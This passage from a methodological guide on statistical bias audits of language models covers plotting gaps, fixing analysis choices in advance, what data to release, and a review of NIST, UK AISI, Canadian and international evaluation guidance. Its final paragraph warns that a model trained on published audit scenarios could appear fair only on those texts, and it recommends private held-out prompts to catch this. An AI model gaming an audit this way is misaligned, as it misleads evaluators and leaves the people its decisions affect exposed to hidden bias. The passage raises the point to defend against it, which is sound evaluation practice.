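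In the plot for Model X, all ten dots are to the right of zero, although seven of the intervals cross it. A second vertical line at the pooled gap of 2.2 points passes through all ten intervals, so the data are compatible with the same bias in every scenario. In the plot for Model Y, three intervals lie entirely outside the shaded range, one to the right and two to the left. Model Z's dots are almost on the zero line, and their intervals are too short to see.

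The three plots need the same horizontal scale. If the plotting software set each scale separately, Z's gaps would fill the width of the plot and look as large as Y's.

Sorting makes random noise look like a steady progression from most to least biased. Even if Model X had a true gap of 2.2 points in every scenario, its measured gaps would typically run from about −0.1 to 4.5, close to the observed range of 0.2 to 4.6. Adding a hollow dot for each partially pooled estimate would make this clear, because X's hollow dots would nearly line up.

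The auditor should plot all scenarios in the same colour or colour them by type of decision. Highlighting only the significant ones would again divide the scenarios into biased and fair, which the plot is meant to avoid. The caption should state whether the intervals allow for multiple tests. Havinga's figure of the gender gaps has a useful second panel, which splits each model's changed decisions into those that favoured the woman and those that favoured the man. It also marks how often Jev's decisions changed when the same prompts were run again.

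### What to fix in advance and what to release

Several choices can change the conclusion, so the auditor should write them down before collecting data:

- The reference group, and which answer is favourable in each scenario.
- The scale for the main result, the method of obtaining choice probabilities, and the weight of each scenario in the pooled gap.
- The margin, with a reason for it.
- The family of tests, the correction and the number of fillings.
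- The treatment of refusals and unreadable answers.

Auditors often overlook how to handle refusals and unclear answers. In their police-dispatch audit, Guey and colleagues excluded these responses when calculating the gaps and reported them separately as non-response rates. That suits a study of the answers a model gives, but if an application treats refusals as rejections, an audit of it should too. An auditor who chooses the rule after seeing the data could pick whichever gives the smaller gap.

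The auditor can still change the plan later, for example after discovering that a scenario has a broken template or that a sample is too small. The report should list each change, the reason for it and the result under the original plan, so that readers can see which analyses came first.

The auditor should release each group's mean choice probability in every scenario, the standard error of each gap, and the raw answers. Readers need the means to convert the gaps to log-odds or ratios. With the standard errors, they can apply a different margin or pool a different selection of scenarios. They can check the raw answers for coding mistakes, such as the 20 refusals that were missed in the study by Kashif and colleagues because of a curly apostrophe. If each row identifies the scenario, filling, name and run, they can also use the raw answers to calculate standard errors with another unit of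 analysis.

Researchers can't always release everything. Havinga published the prompts, the code and every answer from the open models, but published only the numbers derived from the closed model Jev's answers.

### Published guidance

Recent guidance on AI evaluations is mostly about capabilities, such as how well a model answers science questions. The most directly relevant source for the statistics of a bias audit is the checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice. The checklist covers the sample size and smallest detectable effect, corrections for multiple tests, dependence between data points, differences between subgroups, and a public plan with hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules. But only 66 (9%) of the 730 recommendations that the researchers extracted from the papers had fairness or non-discrimination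 as an objective.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary and voluntary. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires an evaluation summary to include a measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level for any interval. For full credit, the summary must also give the number of runs.

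An interval also needs a label stating which scenarios it applies to. NIST's *New Report* warns that common analyses can conflate different notions of performance, a problem that audits share. The uncertainty in Model Y's average gap is 0.9 points for the ten scenarios tested, but 2.4 points if the claim extends to similar scenarios.

The main international guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. *Best Practice* recommends power analysis and documenting changes to the protocol. But it excludes both tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a bias audit measures, and the interpretation of results.

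Two shorter government posts don't mention corrections for multiple tests or the smallest detectable difference, both of which should accompany a count of significant results. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls uncertainty estimates critical and asks for headline findings that non-specialists can understand. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

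The Canadian post also suggests that if two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. This is poor advice for matched data. In the earlier example of five loan applicants, the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely, but the gap is significant in a paired t test. The auditor should instead report an interval for the difference.

Auditors can use *GUIDE-LLM*, a 14-item checklist for behavioural research, to describe how they ran the model. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) introduced the checklist, and the copy in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) lists bias assessment among its uses. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, used the checklist to document model versions,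 access dates, temperature, the number of repeated runs and complete prompts.

Such documentation is still rare. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the results.

Guidance conflicts most on what to release. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to consider publishing results for individual test items and supports releasing transcripts too. The Canadian post instead recommends withholding part of every test set, because developers may train later models on published questions. UK AISI lists the choice of what to share as an open question.

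A model trained on the published scenarios could learn to treat groups equally only in those texts. A reasonable compromise is to release everything for most scenarios but keep the prompts for a few private. The auditor can still publish the means, standard errors and yes-or-no answers for the private scenarios, and can use those scenarios to check whether a later model's gaps have shrunk only on the public ones.
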